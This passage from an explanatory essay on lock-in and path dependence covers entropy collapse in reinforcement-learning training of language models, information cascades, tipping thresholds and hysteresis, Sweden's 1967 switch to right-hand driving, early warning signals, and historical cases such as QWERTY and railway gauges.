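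$$1-\pi = e^{-(1+s)\pi}$$

When the advantage $s$ is small, the chance $\pi$ that a single copy's line survives is approximately $2s$. With an advantage of 5%, the exact solution is 9.4%, so chance eliminates the better type about nine times in ten. The chance that at least one line survives rises to 63% with ten copies and to more than 99% with fifty.

The number of surviving copies therefore matters more than their share of the population. An alternative with 0.1% of a population of 1,000 is a single copy and will probably disappear. In a population of a million, 0.1% is 1,000 copies, and a 5% advantage makes their eventual success almost certain. The effective number of options is the same in both populations because it depends only on shares.

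Extinction is final only if nothing can bring the alternative back. Mutation does this in nature, and inventors or archivists can do it elsewhere, but a returning alternative usually starts small and faces the same odds of dying out. If somebody reintroduced one copy every 100 periods, it would take over 1,000 periods on average before one survived.

The statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher made a related point about whole populations in 1930. His fundamental theorem of natural selection states that selection raises a population's average fitness at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. We can check this for the two yeasts. Their average growth rate rises by $s$ times the change in A's share:

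$$s\cdot\frac{dp}{dt} = s^2\,p(1-p)$$

The right-hand side is the variance of growth rates in the population. It is greatest when the types are equally common and zero when one of them is gone, and selection can then improve nothing further. But types that grow equally well today may differ once conditions change, so variety may still be useful even when the variance is zero.

### Entropy collapse in language models

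Researchers can measure this narrowing directly when they train language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes several solutions to a math or programming problem, a checker marks each one right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes the successful ones more likely. Liu (2026) proves in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* that an idealised form of this training multiplies the probability of each solution strategy by $e^{\tau f}$, where $f$ is the strategy's average success rate and $\tau$ is the amount of training, and then rescales the results to add up to one. Shares under the replicator equation change in the same way when growth rates are constant.

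Researchers track the narrowing by policy entropy, the average entropy of a model's choice of the next token (a word or part of a word). Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that it dropped sharply early in training whenever nobody intervened to preserve it. They trained eleven models from four families, and according to a summary of the paper on Leon Ericsson's blog (2025), the first twelfth of training used up 73% of the entropy and produced 76% of the eventual gain in performance. Cui and colleagues fitted the relation between entropy $H$ and performance $R$ with the formula

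$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Since $e^H$ is the effective number of options, performance rises by $a$ points for each effective option the model loses, according to the formula. This number cannot fall below one, so performance cannot rise above $b-a$. With $a$ and $b$ estimated from the first 36 steps, the formula predicted performance over the next 200 steps to within about one percentage point.

Reinforcement learning can raise entropy as well as reduce it. Rewarding a token that the model already favours or penalising a rare one narrows the distribution, and doing the opposite widens it. In practice, training mostly narrows the distribution because models already tend to favour the right answers before it starts. Liu proves that entropy rises at first if the more successful strategies start with low enough probability. The same happens in the yeast example, where the effective number of strains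 rises from about 1.01 to 2 as a better strain grows from 0.1% to half of the vat.

A collapsed model can be hard to retrain because the training algorithm uses only solutions that the model writes. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares each solution with the average of a group of solutions to the same problem. A strategy that the model uses 10% of the time appears in 57% of groups of eight, while one it uses 0.1% of the time appears in 0.8%. When all eight solutions earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them, just as selection does not change a population without variation.

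Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether narrowing makes later change harder. They trained a model on competition mathematics and then on AppWorld, a set of tasks that require operating other software, and also tried the reverse order. GRPO had removed nearly 90% of the entropy, and models trained with it did poorly on the second task. Models trained with methods that preserve entropy kept learning. Becker, Philips and Garg (2026), in *Continued Training with Entropy Preserving RL*, got a similar result with a larger model. GRPO did as well as an entropy-preserving method on the first task, but on the second its performance rose and then declined.

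Both results fit the claim that narrowing makes later correction harder, but neither isolates the effect of narrowing. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, each model kept its own training method for the second task, so the GRPO model started that task narrower and kept narrowing during it. Its entropy recovered briefly when the new task began, so the collapse was not an absorbing state. Becker and colleagues' company, Applied Compute, sells customised models, so it has an interest in the result.

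### Remedies and the supposed ceiling

The obvious remedies work poorly. Developers can make a model choose more randomly during training, but *Scaling Up RL* (2025) presents evidence that this only delays the collapse. They can also add a fixed reward for entropy, but Becker and colleagues found that a small reward fails to stop the decline and a large one makes the model write incoherent text. The useful range between them is narrow and shifts. A government that tries to balance two technologies with a fixed subsidy has much the same difficulty in Arthur's model.

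More selective methods do better. Cui and colleagues restrict the updates that narrow the distribution most, which affect only a small fraction of tokens. In verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running their method, they report that the better of its two versions raised the average score on seven mathematics tests from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter one. Entropy stayed more than ten times as high as under GRPO.

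Another approach changes the limits on each update. Many algorithms let a token's probability rise or fall by only about 20% at a time, so a token at 1% can rise to about 1.2%. Raising the upper limit to 28% without changing the lower one lets rare tokens gain more probability per update. Petrenko and colleagues adjust the upper limit continually, loosening it when entropy falls below its starting level and tightening it when entropy rises above it.

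Developers can also return a model to an earlier state. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes a procedure that detects a lasting fall in entropy while rewards have stopped rising. It then restores a copy of the model saved before the collapse and resumes training with a larger reward for entropy. Few other systems can be restored this way. For example, no one can return a car market to its condition in 1896.

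Some of the collapse may come from numerical errors rather than learning. Petrenko and colleagues found that common training software rounded probabilities so that rare tokens reached their upper limit too early. When they corrected the rounding and used a more precise number format, one algorithm that had lost entropy began to gain it. They suggest that such errors may explain some earlier reports of collapse.

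The ceiling in Cui and colleagues' formula is also less strict than it looks. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) rewarded entropy only when it fell below its starting level. Entropy dipped and then returned to about where it began, but the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition kept improving and overtook that of a model whose entropy had collapsed. The formula therefore predicts what happens without intervention, but does not limit what an intervention can achieve. The relation between entropy and performance also varied by task. Lower entropy went with much better scores on a coding test (a rank correlation of −0.89), but with worse scores on an instruction-following test (0.63).

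*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) explains part of the inconsistency. A model's entropy can fall because the model makes fewer kinds of mistake, words the same solution in fewer ways, or loses whole methods of solving a problem. Only the last removes useful alternatives. Yu and colleagues sorted valid solutions by method and computed the effective number of methods. Under one training algorithm, token entropy fell almost to zero within the first quarter of training, but the effective number of methods fell by only 16% in a smaller model and 14% in a larger one.

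Some methods became less common in every run that Yu and colleagues could report. Models that kept more of their methods were more likely to solve a problem at least once in 64 attempts. The evidence is thin because the researchers ran each algorithm only once on two models from the same family.

Repeated attempts matter because they reveal rare abilities. A model that solves a hard problem in 5% of attempts has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If training cuts the 5% to 0.1%, that chance drops to 6%. Liu proves that when each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any shift between strategies that raises the average success rate makes at least one problem harder to solve. The result depends on that assumption, because if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, concentrating on it makes no problem harder to solve.

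### When everyone agrees but nobody is sure

A population can also be unanimous and still easy to change. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how this happens in their 1992 model of information cascades, in which people sensibly ignore their private information and follow those before them. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the model and later research.

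Suppose a new crop is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one. Farmers decide one after another whether to plant it. Each has run a trial that is right 70% of the time. They can see what earlier farmers planted but not how those farmers' trials went. The first farmer follows her trial. If she plants the new crop and the second farmer's trial also favored it, he plants it too. If his trial favored the old one, the two results cancel out and he tosses a coin.

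If the first two farmers have planted the crop, the third can calculate a 75% chance that it is the better choice. A bad trial of her own lowers this to 57%, so she plants it anyway. The fourth farmer cannot infer her trial result from her decision, so he is in the same position she was. Even after a thousand farmers have planted the crop, the next one can learn only from the first two decisions and puts the probability at 75%, which means that about one such consensus in four is wrong.

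Now an agricultural college publishes a single bad trial, no more reliable than anyone else's. A farmer whose own trial was also bad puts the chance that the crop is better at 36%, so he doesn't plant it. Private trials affect decisions again, and later farmers can learn from those decisions. If the college publishes three bad trials instead, everyone stops planting the crop, including farmers whose own trials were good.

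All the farmers in this example plant the same crop, but they are not certain it is the better one. A bad trial has no effect on planting if one farmer keeps it to herself, but it can break the consensus once everyone knows of it. If the farmers could see one another's trials from the start, they would eventually settle on the better crop and grow more confident with every trial. A few bad results would then rightly change little.

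Bikhchandani and colleagues mention a case with much higher stakes, in which patients waiting for a transplant turn down good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue refused them. A doctor who tells the next patient why the others refused might be enough to change the decision. Information works here because a patient gains nothing from making the same choice as the others. The drivers on Arthur's island gain from driving on the same side as everyone else, so they could all learn that the left is safer and still keep to the right.

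## Thresholds: why a correction may need a minimum size

On Arthur's island, a correction has to get most drivers to switch sides together. One that is slightly too small fails completely, though a slightly larger one may succeed completely. Some lakes and ocean currents have similar thresholds, and one short equation can explain how these thresholds work.

### A system with two stable states

Let $x$ be the state of a system and $h$ the pressure on it from outside:

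$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x - x^3 + h$$

Without outside pressure, the system can rest at $x=-1$ or $x=1$. It can also balance at $x=0$, but the slightest disturbance sends it to $x=-1$ or $x=1$, depending on which side of zero it moves to.

Suppose the system rests at −1 and gets a single push. A push of 0.9 takes it to −0.1, and it slides back to −1. A push of 1.1 takes it to 0.1, and it moves on to 1 by itself.

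Sustained pressure moves the resting state and the divide closer together. At $h=0.2$ the system settles at −0.88, and it returns to −1 if the pressure stops. At $h = 2/(3\sqrt{3})$, or about 0.385, the resting state and the divide meet, and above that value neither exists. The system then moves to the upper state, the only one left. Mathematicians call this merging and disappearance a fold (or saddle-node) bifurcation.

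| Sustained pressure $h$ | Resting state | Smallest push that flips the system | Height of the barrier | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 2.00 |
| 0.2 | −0.88 | 0.67 | 0.082 | 1.32 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | 0.45 | 0.025 | 0.86 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | 0.11 | 0.0003 | 0.19 |

Two corrections that would each fail alone can therefore work together. Neither a push of 0.5 nor a pressure of 0.3 has a lasting effect by itself, but the push flips the system if it is applied while the pressure is on.

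Once the system has flipped, removing the pressure does not bring it back. It settles at 1 and stays there until a pressure of more than 0.385 pushes it the other way. For any pressure between −0.385 and 0.385, the system may be in either state, depending on its history, which is called hysteresis. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) gives the example of shallow lakes, which can be clear and full of water plants or turbid with algae. Restoring the old state after such a shift typically means reducing the cause well below the level that triggered the shift.

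This is milder in one respect than lock-in in Arthur's model, because the pressure needed to reverse the change stays the same however long one waits. The leader's advantage there keeps growing after it crosses the barrier.

### Random shocks

Most real systems also receive small random shocks. A single shock fades, but a run of them in the same direction can carry the system over the divide. The physicist Hendrik Kramers worked out in 1940 how long this takes. When the shocks are weak, the expected waiting time is roughly

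$$T \approx C\,e^{\Delta V/D}$$

Here $D$ is the strength of the noise and $\Delta V$ is the height of the barrier. If we picture the state as a ball in a valley, $\Delta V$ is how high the ball must climb to reach the next valley. The factor $C$ depends on the shape of the landscape and has much less effect.

Without outside pressure, the barrier in the two-state model is 0.25. With a noise strength of 0.05, the system takes an average of about 660 time units to flip. Halving the noise strength raises the average to about 98,000.

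Because of the exponential, even a small correction can greatly shorten the expected wait. A pressure of 0.2 is about half of what would flip the system directly, but it lowers the barrier to 0.082. With the weaker noise, that cuts the expected wait from about 98,000 to about 150. A correction below the threshold can therefore still work in a noisy system, provided that it lasts. Its effect is hard to see because the system changes little until a chance run of shocks flips it.

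Unwanted changes can come early for the same reason. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) points out that noise takes less time to flip a system as the system nears its threshold, so it may flip before reaching it.

### Firms that wait

A firm can have its own threshold even if it ignores what other firms do. Entering a market often involves sunk costs, which the firm cannot recover if it leaves. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, modelled a firm that can enter or leave while the price of its product moves at random. By entering, the firm gives up its option to enter later and gains the option to leave, and leaving reverses this exchange. The firm therefore enters only when the price is well above its running costs plus the interest on the cost of entry. It leaves only when the price is well below its running costs minus the interest on the cost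 of exit. At prices in between, it neither enters nor leaves.

Suppose a firm can make one unit a year for \$1, entry costs \$4, exit is free, and the interest rate is 2.5%. If the price never changed, the firm would enter above \$1.10 and leave below \$1. If the price has no trend but an annual volatility of 10%, the firm in Dixit's model enters above \$1.47 and leaves below \$0.77.

At a price of \$1.20, then, a firm already in the market stays, and an identical firm outside does not enter. A 10-cent subsidy does not bring the second firm in, and a 10-cent tax does not drive the first one out. But if the price rises to \$1.50 for a while, the second firm enters and remains after the price falls back to \$1.20.

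Dixit found that this hysteresis is significant even when sunk costs are small. If entry costs only 40 cents in the example, the firm enters when the price rises to about \$1.17 and leaves when it falls to about \$0.87. The gap between those prices is about thirty times as wide as it would be with a constant price.

Lower sunk costs tend to narrow the range, according to *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Steadier prices may also narrow it, depending on how the prices move. A government that wants firms to respond more readily therefore has a stronger case for reducing entry costs than for steadying prices.

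### When people wait for one another

In a coordination problem, each person holds back because the others do. Suppose that 100 firms use one technical standard and each would adopt another if at least 60 of the others had done so. If a campaign pays 50 firms to switch, they will all go back when the payments stop. If it pays 61, it can stop paying once they have switched, because each of them will have 60 others using the new standard, and the remaining 39 will follow.

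Bramson traces the phrase "tipping point" to Morton Grodzins, who used it in 1957 for the number of non-white residents at which white residents began to leave a neighbourhood.

People usually differ in how many others must act before they join in, so the outcome can depend on one person. The sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people. One will riot without any example, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to 99. Everyone ends up rioting. If the person who was waiting for one rioter now waits for two, the riot stops at a single person, although the rest of the crowd is the same. A very small correction can therefore be enough if it reaches the right person, but an outsider would rarely know who that is.

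### Sweden changes sides

Sweden drove on the left until 1967, and no small incentive could have changed that. David Baldwin's *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving* describes how the country switched sides all at once, with 2 million vehicles on its roads. Parliament had considered a first bill some forty years earlier. In a 1955 referendum, 83% voted to stay on the left, but in May 1963 Parliament approved the change by almost six to one.

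The main reason was traffic with neighbouring countries. About 1.5 million vehicles crossed the Swedish border in 1955, and forecasters expected at least 15 million in 1970. Accidents involving Swedish cars abroad and foreign cars in Sweden were also rising faster than the number of crossings.

The government gave the job to a six-person commission, which had more than four years to prepare. Most of the work could go ahead while everyone still drove on the left. Road crews put up or replaced about 220,000 signs and kept many of the new ones covered. They painted the new road markings in white, and drivers obeyed the old yellow ones until the day of the change. Buses had doors on the wrong side for driving on the right, so operators rebuilt or replaced the buses. About 1,650 of the 7,700 buses in service at the change had doors on both sides. Cars needed little more than new headlamps, because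 most already had the steering wheel on the left.

The only preparation the commission ruled out was letting drivers practise. In simulations, people who switched to driving on the right and then back to the left made more mistakes than people who had never switched, so a partial change would have been worse than none.

The work cost over 600 million kronor, or about \$120 million, compared with an estimate of 16 million kronor for making the change in 1943. A temporary vehicle tax paid for almost all of it. Baldwin puts the cost at 5% of what Sweden spent on motor transport in a year.

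Early on Sunday, 3 September 1967, the authorities stopped traffic for five hours in most of Sweden and for up to 28 hours in Stockholm. At 5 a.m. drivers moved to the right side of the road. The authorities also lowered speed limits, and nearly 150,000 volunteers helped pedestrians at crossings.

Over the next two months, fatal accidents were far fewer than usual for the time of year, and total accidents were about average. Cyclists and moped riders had more injuries than usual in the first few weeks. According to a survey, the average driver drifted back to the left at least once. By then 57% of Swedes approved of the change and 20% opposed it, though Baldwin suggests that some may only have accepted what they could no longer prevent.

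The gain in safety did not last. The Adam Smith Institute's *When Sweden switched driving lanes* reports that motor insurance claims fell by 40% but returned to their old level within six weeks, and that accidents were back to normal by 1969. Caution and lower speed limits probably caused much of the initial fall. The switch to driving on the right did last. No single driver could have changed the standard, but a planned switch did, and the new standard needed little enforcement because anyone who kept to the left would have met oncoming traffic.

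Sweden had advantages that many locked-in systems lack, since one authority could set a date for everybody and everyone could see whether the others complied. The users of a computer system or a keyboard may have no common authority, and those who keep the old one suffer much less than a driver on the wrong side of the road. They could switch all at once, as Sweden did, only if somebody first solved these problems.

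### Seeing a threshold in advance

People who manage a lake or a fishery usually do not know where its threshold is, whereas Sweden's planners knew what they had to move and by how much. Researchers have therefore looked for signs that a system is nearing a threshold.

In the two-state model, slower recovery from small disturbances may be such a sign. The recovery rate, in the last column of the table above, falls from 2 to 0.19 as the pressure rises from 0 to 0.38, so a disturbance takes about ten times as long to fade, an effect called critical slowing down. When recovery is slow, each reading resembles the previous one more closely (higher autocorrelation), and disturbances pile up (higher variance). Marten Scheffer and colleagues made these warning signs widely known in a 2009 article in *Nature*. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes also cite work by Dakos and colleagues, who found rising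 autocorrelation in climate records before major shifts in the distant past.

The signs can appear without a threshold, because some smooth and harmless changes also involve slower recovery. A real shift can also happen without them if it is caused by a sudden shock, a chance run of small shocks, or pressure that changes faster than the system can follow. In some models, recovery speeds up near the threshold because the valley gets narrower instead of flatter. In systems with several interacting parts, the usual signs may emerge only very close to the threshold, as *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* shows with three simple cases.

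Warning signs look more reliable in hindsight than they are. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) cautions that researchers can choose measurements, filters and alarm levels that identify past shifts accurately but fail on future ones. A sudden shift also raises variance and autocorrelation by itself. *Examining the research methods of early warning signals in clinical psychology* found that some studies of patients had not made sure to measure these signals before the shift, so the researchers may have mistaken the change itself for a warning.

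In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by calculating the signals only from data available at each moment. They used temperature records from ten honey bee colonies in northern Italy. Five were heavily infested with a parasitic mite and collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived. The researchers scored each signal by how well it separated the two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

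| Indicator | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The best indicator was a falling average, which needs no theory of thresholds, but it was still weak. Proverbio and colleagues set an alarm on it at the level that worked best in hindsight. With daily data, the alarm went off for all five colonies that survived but only three of the five that collapsed. With more frequent readings, it went off for all ten colonies.

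Ten colonies are too few to rank the indicators with confidence, and temperature is a poor measure of how many bees a colony has. In Proverbio and colleagues' models, a colony also shrinks steadily toward zero as its bees die faster, without the sudden drop of a fold, so we can learn little from the test about systems that do have one. But the researchers' simulations suggest a more general difficulty, because one year of data gave no lasting significant signal even with the right type of threshold and a direct count of bees. With a 27-year record, the signal took about 1,600 days to emerge, and few colonies with a mite problem survive that long.

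A weak warning can still be worth having. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) argues that a warning system's value depends on the costs and benefits of acting on it and on how much time it leaves to act. If treating a hive were free and harmless, a beekeeper would treat every hive and need no warning. If treatment is cheap, an alarm that is often wrong may be good enough. A response as expensive as Sweden's requires much better evidence than these indicators have provided so far.

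### Crossing a threshold briefly

People who discover that they have crossed a threshold may still have time to go back. Suppose the pressure in the two-state model jumps from 0 to 0.5, well above the threshold of 0.385. The system takes about 5 units of time to move from −1 to 0. If the pressure returns to 0 before the system gets there, the system goes back to −1. At a pressure of 0.4, just above the threshold, the system takes about 17 units to reach 0.

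Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, derived a general rule for such overshoots. Near a fold, doubling the time above the threshold cuts the safe excess to a quarter. Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, applied the rule to global warming that peaks and then falls back to 1.5°C. An overshoot is safe if

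$$\chi < \frac{16\,\tau^2}{t_e^2}$$

where $t_e$ is the time above the threshold and $\tau$ is the time the system takes to recover from a disturbance at 1.5°C. The excess $\chi$ is measured as a fraction of the distance between the threshold and 1.5°C. For a threshold at 4°C and a recovery time of 100 years, the world could exceed the threshold by about 0.6°C for 800 years, but by only about 0.16°C for 1,600 years.

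A higher peak in warming can therefore be safer than a lower one if warming falls back sooner. Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues simulated the system of ocean currents known as the Atlantic overturning circulation, with an assumed threshold of 4°C. The circulation collapsed when warming peaked at 5°C and took about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5°C. When warming peaked at 6°C but settled within 1,150 years, the circulation weakened and then recovered.

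Other parts of the climate can survive only a much shorter overshoot. In the same study, the limit for the Amazon forest and the Indian monsoon was years or decades. When warming peaked at 5°C and returned to 1.5°C in 120 years, the model ice cap survived but the forest died back. When warming peaked at 3.5°C and took 350 years to return, the forest survived but the ice cap was lost.

These figures come from very simple models, and the true thresholds are highly uncertain. Cooling the planet that fast may also be beyond any available technology. *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024) found that for short overshoots the safe excess is substantially smaller than the earlier rule implied. One part of the climate can also push another over its threshold. Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues (2026), in *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems*,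 showed that the second part can recover from this too, depending on how strongly the two are connected and how much faster the second changes than the first.

The delay protects bad states as well as good ones. To move the two-state system from −1 to 1, a pressure of 0.5 has to last for 5 units of time. If it stops after 4, the system returns to −1, even though the pressure was strong enough. If it stops after 6, the system continues to 1 on its own.

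## How often lock-in is found in history and experiments

Models show that lock-in is possible, but not how often it happens. The survival of many old standards is weak evidence that lock-in is common, since a standard may last simply because nothing better has come along. Safety pins, for example, look much as they did in 1849, and few people would attribute that to a historical accident.

To show that an outcome was path dependent, a researcher needs evidence that different early events would have led to another outcome, even with the same technology and tastes. To show that people are stuck with something worse, the researcher also needs evidence that the other outcome would have been better. Both claims concern events that never happened, so a single history can rarely settle them. Better evidence comes from cases where much the same process happened several times, and from large shocks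 that disrupted a settled pattern.

### Three degrees of path dependence

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), sort claims of path dependence by what they imply about efficiency:

- In the *first degree*, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Someone who happens to part his hair on the left may do so for life and lose nothing by it.
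- In the *second degree*, people choose sensibly with the information they have, and learn later that another path would have been better. By then it costs too much to change.
- In the *third degree*, people end up with the worse outcome even though a better one was known and feasible, either when they chose or at some later time.

The victory of the VHS video format over Betamax could illustrate any of the three degrees of path dependence. It would be first-degree if the formats were equally good, second-degree if Betamax turned out better in ways nobody could have foreseen, and third-degree if most buyers preferred Betamax from the start but none of them knew that the others did.

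Liebowitz and Margolis argue that Betamax was not the better format for most buyers, because VHS tapes ran longer. In a 2008 encyclopedia article, the economic historian Douglas Puffert accepts their evidence on quality but not their conclusion that path dependence played no part. He cites research by Michael Cusumano and colleagues, who found that manufacturers and distributors backed VHS partly because they saw others backing it. Early Sony cassettes were also too short to record an American football game, and this temporary limitation may have had a permanent effect.

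Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that third-degree cases are common, since anyone who knows of a better outcome can try to profit from it. In Arthur's example of a technology that starts out worse but improves faster, an owner could sell it below cost at first and raise the price later, but would have to know in advance that it will improve. Liebowitz and Margolis also treat getting everyone to agree as a cost like any other. If agreement is too expensive, the better outcome was not feasible and the case is second-degree. That leaves very few possible third-degree cases. The economist Paul David, who did much to develop the idea of path dependence, called the category incoherent.

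Second-degree cases matter most to the question of how to keep later change possible. Liebowitz and Margolis do not consider these outcomes inefficient in any meaningful sense, given what people knew. But people who expect to learn more can prepare for it. Even if A is the best choice for someone who must pick A or B today, keeping both in use for a few years may be better.

### QWERTY

David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) made the typewriter keyboard the standard example of path dependence. On his account, the layout reduced jamming on an early machine that soon went out of use. QWERTY then won because schools and manuals happened to teach eight-finger touch typing on it first. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. August Dvorak's rival layout, introduced in the 1930s, never gained more than a small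 following.

David also repeated a claim that retraining a typist on the Dvorak layout pays for itself within ten days. If that claim were true, QWERTY would be a third-degree case, because any large office could profit by retraining its own staff. The claim comes from a 1944 US Navy trial, which Liebowitz and Margolis criticized thoroughly in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990).

The Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak keyboards. After about 83 hours, their average speed had risen 75%, from 32 to 56 words a minute. Another 18 typists had further training on QWERTY and improved 28%, from 29 to 37 words a minute. But the Navy did not report how the two groups were chosen. It also measured them differently, comparing the first and last test scores for the Dvorak group but the averages of the first four and last four for the QWERTY group, which makes that group's progress look smaller. Dvorak, who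 held the patent on his keyboard, was then working for the Navy as a time-and-motion expert.

Liebowitz and Margolis put more trust in a trial that Earle Strong ran in 1956 for the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the US government. Ten typists practised on the Dvorak layout for four hours a day and needed more than 25 days to regain their old speed. Strong then trained them further alongside ten QWERTY typists, who improved more. This trial was small too, and Dvorak's supporters complain that Strong had opposed the layout beforehand and that nobody else could check his raw data. He also tested only people who already typed on QWERTY. Their difficulties are a good reason not to retrain such people, but the trial doesn't show how fast people would type if everyone had learned another layout from the start.

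Later estimates of Dvorak's advantage are modest. Puffert reports that Liebowitz and Margolis cite ergonomic studies that put it at 2% to 6% at most, while the design researcher Donald Norman estimates about 10%. At 5%, a typist who spent a hundred hours retraining would make up that time after 2,000 hours of typing. A full-time typist could reach that point in a year or two, but someone who types for half an hour a day would need about eleven years.

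Computers have since removed much of the obstacle that David described. Anyone can now select the Dvorak layout in a computer's settings instead of finding a special machine, yet few people do. Adults now stay on QWERTY mostly because they learned to type on it, and they could learn another layout without waiting for anyone else to switch.

It is still unclear whether QWERTY first became dominant by accident. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that typists on other keyboards also won speed contests and that manufacturers competed fiercely, so they infer that QWERTY must have been as good as its rivals. They suggest manufacturers could have trained typists on other layouts, but Puffert notes they offer no evidence that any did so while QWERTY was becoming dominant. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, argue that the layout was part of an efficient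 business strategy in which patents and other intellectual property were important. QWERTY may well be a second-degree case with a small loss, but the evidence does not support the stronger claim that people could have switched profitably and failed to.

### Railway gauges and coal wagons

Railways provide better evidence, because many regions separately chose a gauge (the distance between the rails). The engineer George Stephenson had worked on a coal tramway near Newcastle with a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches. He kept that gauge for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became the model for many others. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. More than half of the world's railway routes now use Stephenson's gauge, although many engineers would choose a broader one if they could start again.

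From the late 1830s, some railway builders chose broad gauges to make room for more powerful engines. Changes in locomotive design soon removed most of that advantage, but the broad tracks remained. From the 1860s, others chose narrow gauges, which allow sharper curves in mountains. The choice often depended on which engineer happened to be in charge, and later railways nearly always used the same gauge as the lines they connected to. By the 1870s, six gauges were in wide use in North America.

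Many railways did convert. The Great Western Railway in Britain gave up its broad gauge in 1892, after more than half a century. North American companies agreed on a common standard soon after long-distance traffic grew. In 1886, railways across the American South moved one rail three inches inward on more than 11,000 miles of track, in about two days. The switch was coordinated, like Sweden's, but private companies organised it among themselves.

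All these conversions moved toward a gauge that was already common. Puffert finds that every region with a single gauge settled on one of the earliest ones, and that no significant part of the world has escaped the influence of its early gauge choices. Increasing returns had kept each regional gauge in place, but they also gave small networks a reason to join larger ones. A railway could therefore escape a local lock-in by adopting a larger network's gauge, but it had no similar way to leave the world standard for a better gauge.

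Puffert attributes the losses to limited foresight, since many early builders planned local lines and did not expect them to join a continental network. That makes gauges a second-degree case in Liebowitz and Margolis's terms.

Britain's coal wagons come closer to third-degree path dependence. Until the mid-twentieth century, British railways carried coal in small, outdated wagons. The historian Peter Scott estimated that larger wagons under the railways' control would have saved about 56% of operating costs and earned society a return of about 24%. Another historian, Va Nee Van Vleck, had defended the small wagons as convenient for small deliveries, but Scott found that few coal users benefited from them.

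Collieries and others owned many of the wagons, and regulations required the railways either to carry them at set rates or to pay their owners heavy compensation. A railway would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. Ordinary investment had not solved the problem, but after the Second World War the government nationalised both the mines and the railways, and modern wagons soon followed. Whether the case belongs to the third degree is still uncertain, because Scott did not ask whether an earlier change in the rules would have been worth its cost.

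### Running the same history several times

Experimenters, unlike historians, can start several identical markets at once. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, for two experiments in which they could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were divided among eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in every world.

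The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity among the participants who saw no download counts. In all eight worlds of both experiments, popular songs were more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, than they were in that group. Different songs succeeded in different worlds. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. One song that Watts later described ranked 26th in quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. When the researchers sorted the songs by number of downloads, the results became more unequal and less predictable.

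This is strong evidence that other outcomes were attainable, because each world had the same songs and the same kinds of people. Anyone who saw only one world would have seen growing agreement about which songs were good, and might well have attributed it to the songs' quality. But the experiment does not show that the winners were hard to displace. Participants lost nothing by choosing an unpopular song, and the operator of such a site could weaken the effect by hiding the counts.

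Salganik and Watts tested this in a later experiment by showing some participants reversed counts, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. The false counts had a lasting effect on the market. For most songs, the false popularity partly came true, but the very best songs recovered in the long run.

Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan (2009) tested the stronger claim that people get stuck on something worse. They put participants into groups of four, each with two players of one type and two of another, similar to buyers and sellers. Participants chose between two trading platforms over 15 rounds, but only one platform, usually the worse one, was available for the first five. In a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), Hossain and Morgan report that none of 60 such markets stayed on the worse platform. Even when the better platform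 arrived later and had the higher fee, it reached 90% of the market after four rounds, according to HKUST (2010), the Hong Kong university where Hossain worked.

The payoffs help explain why. In one version of the game, they were as follows, after fees:

| Situation | Payoff per round |
|---|---|
| All four on the better platform | 9 each |
| All four on the worse platform | 7 each |
| One buyer and one seller on each platform | 7 on the better platform, 5 on the worse |
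| One player alone on the better platform | 1 for that player |

A player who leaves the worse platform alone loses 6 in that round. If the others follow at once, she gains 2 in every later round and recovers her loss after three. If one player of the other type moves with her, neither loses anything, so the critical mass is two players. Ten rounds remain in which they can coordinate the move.

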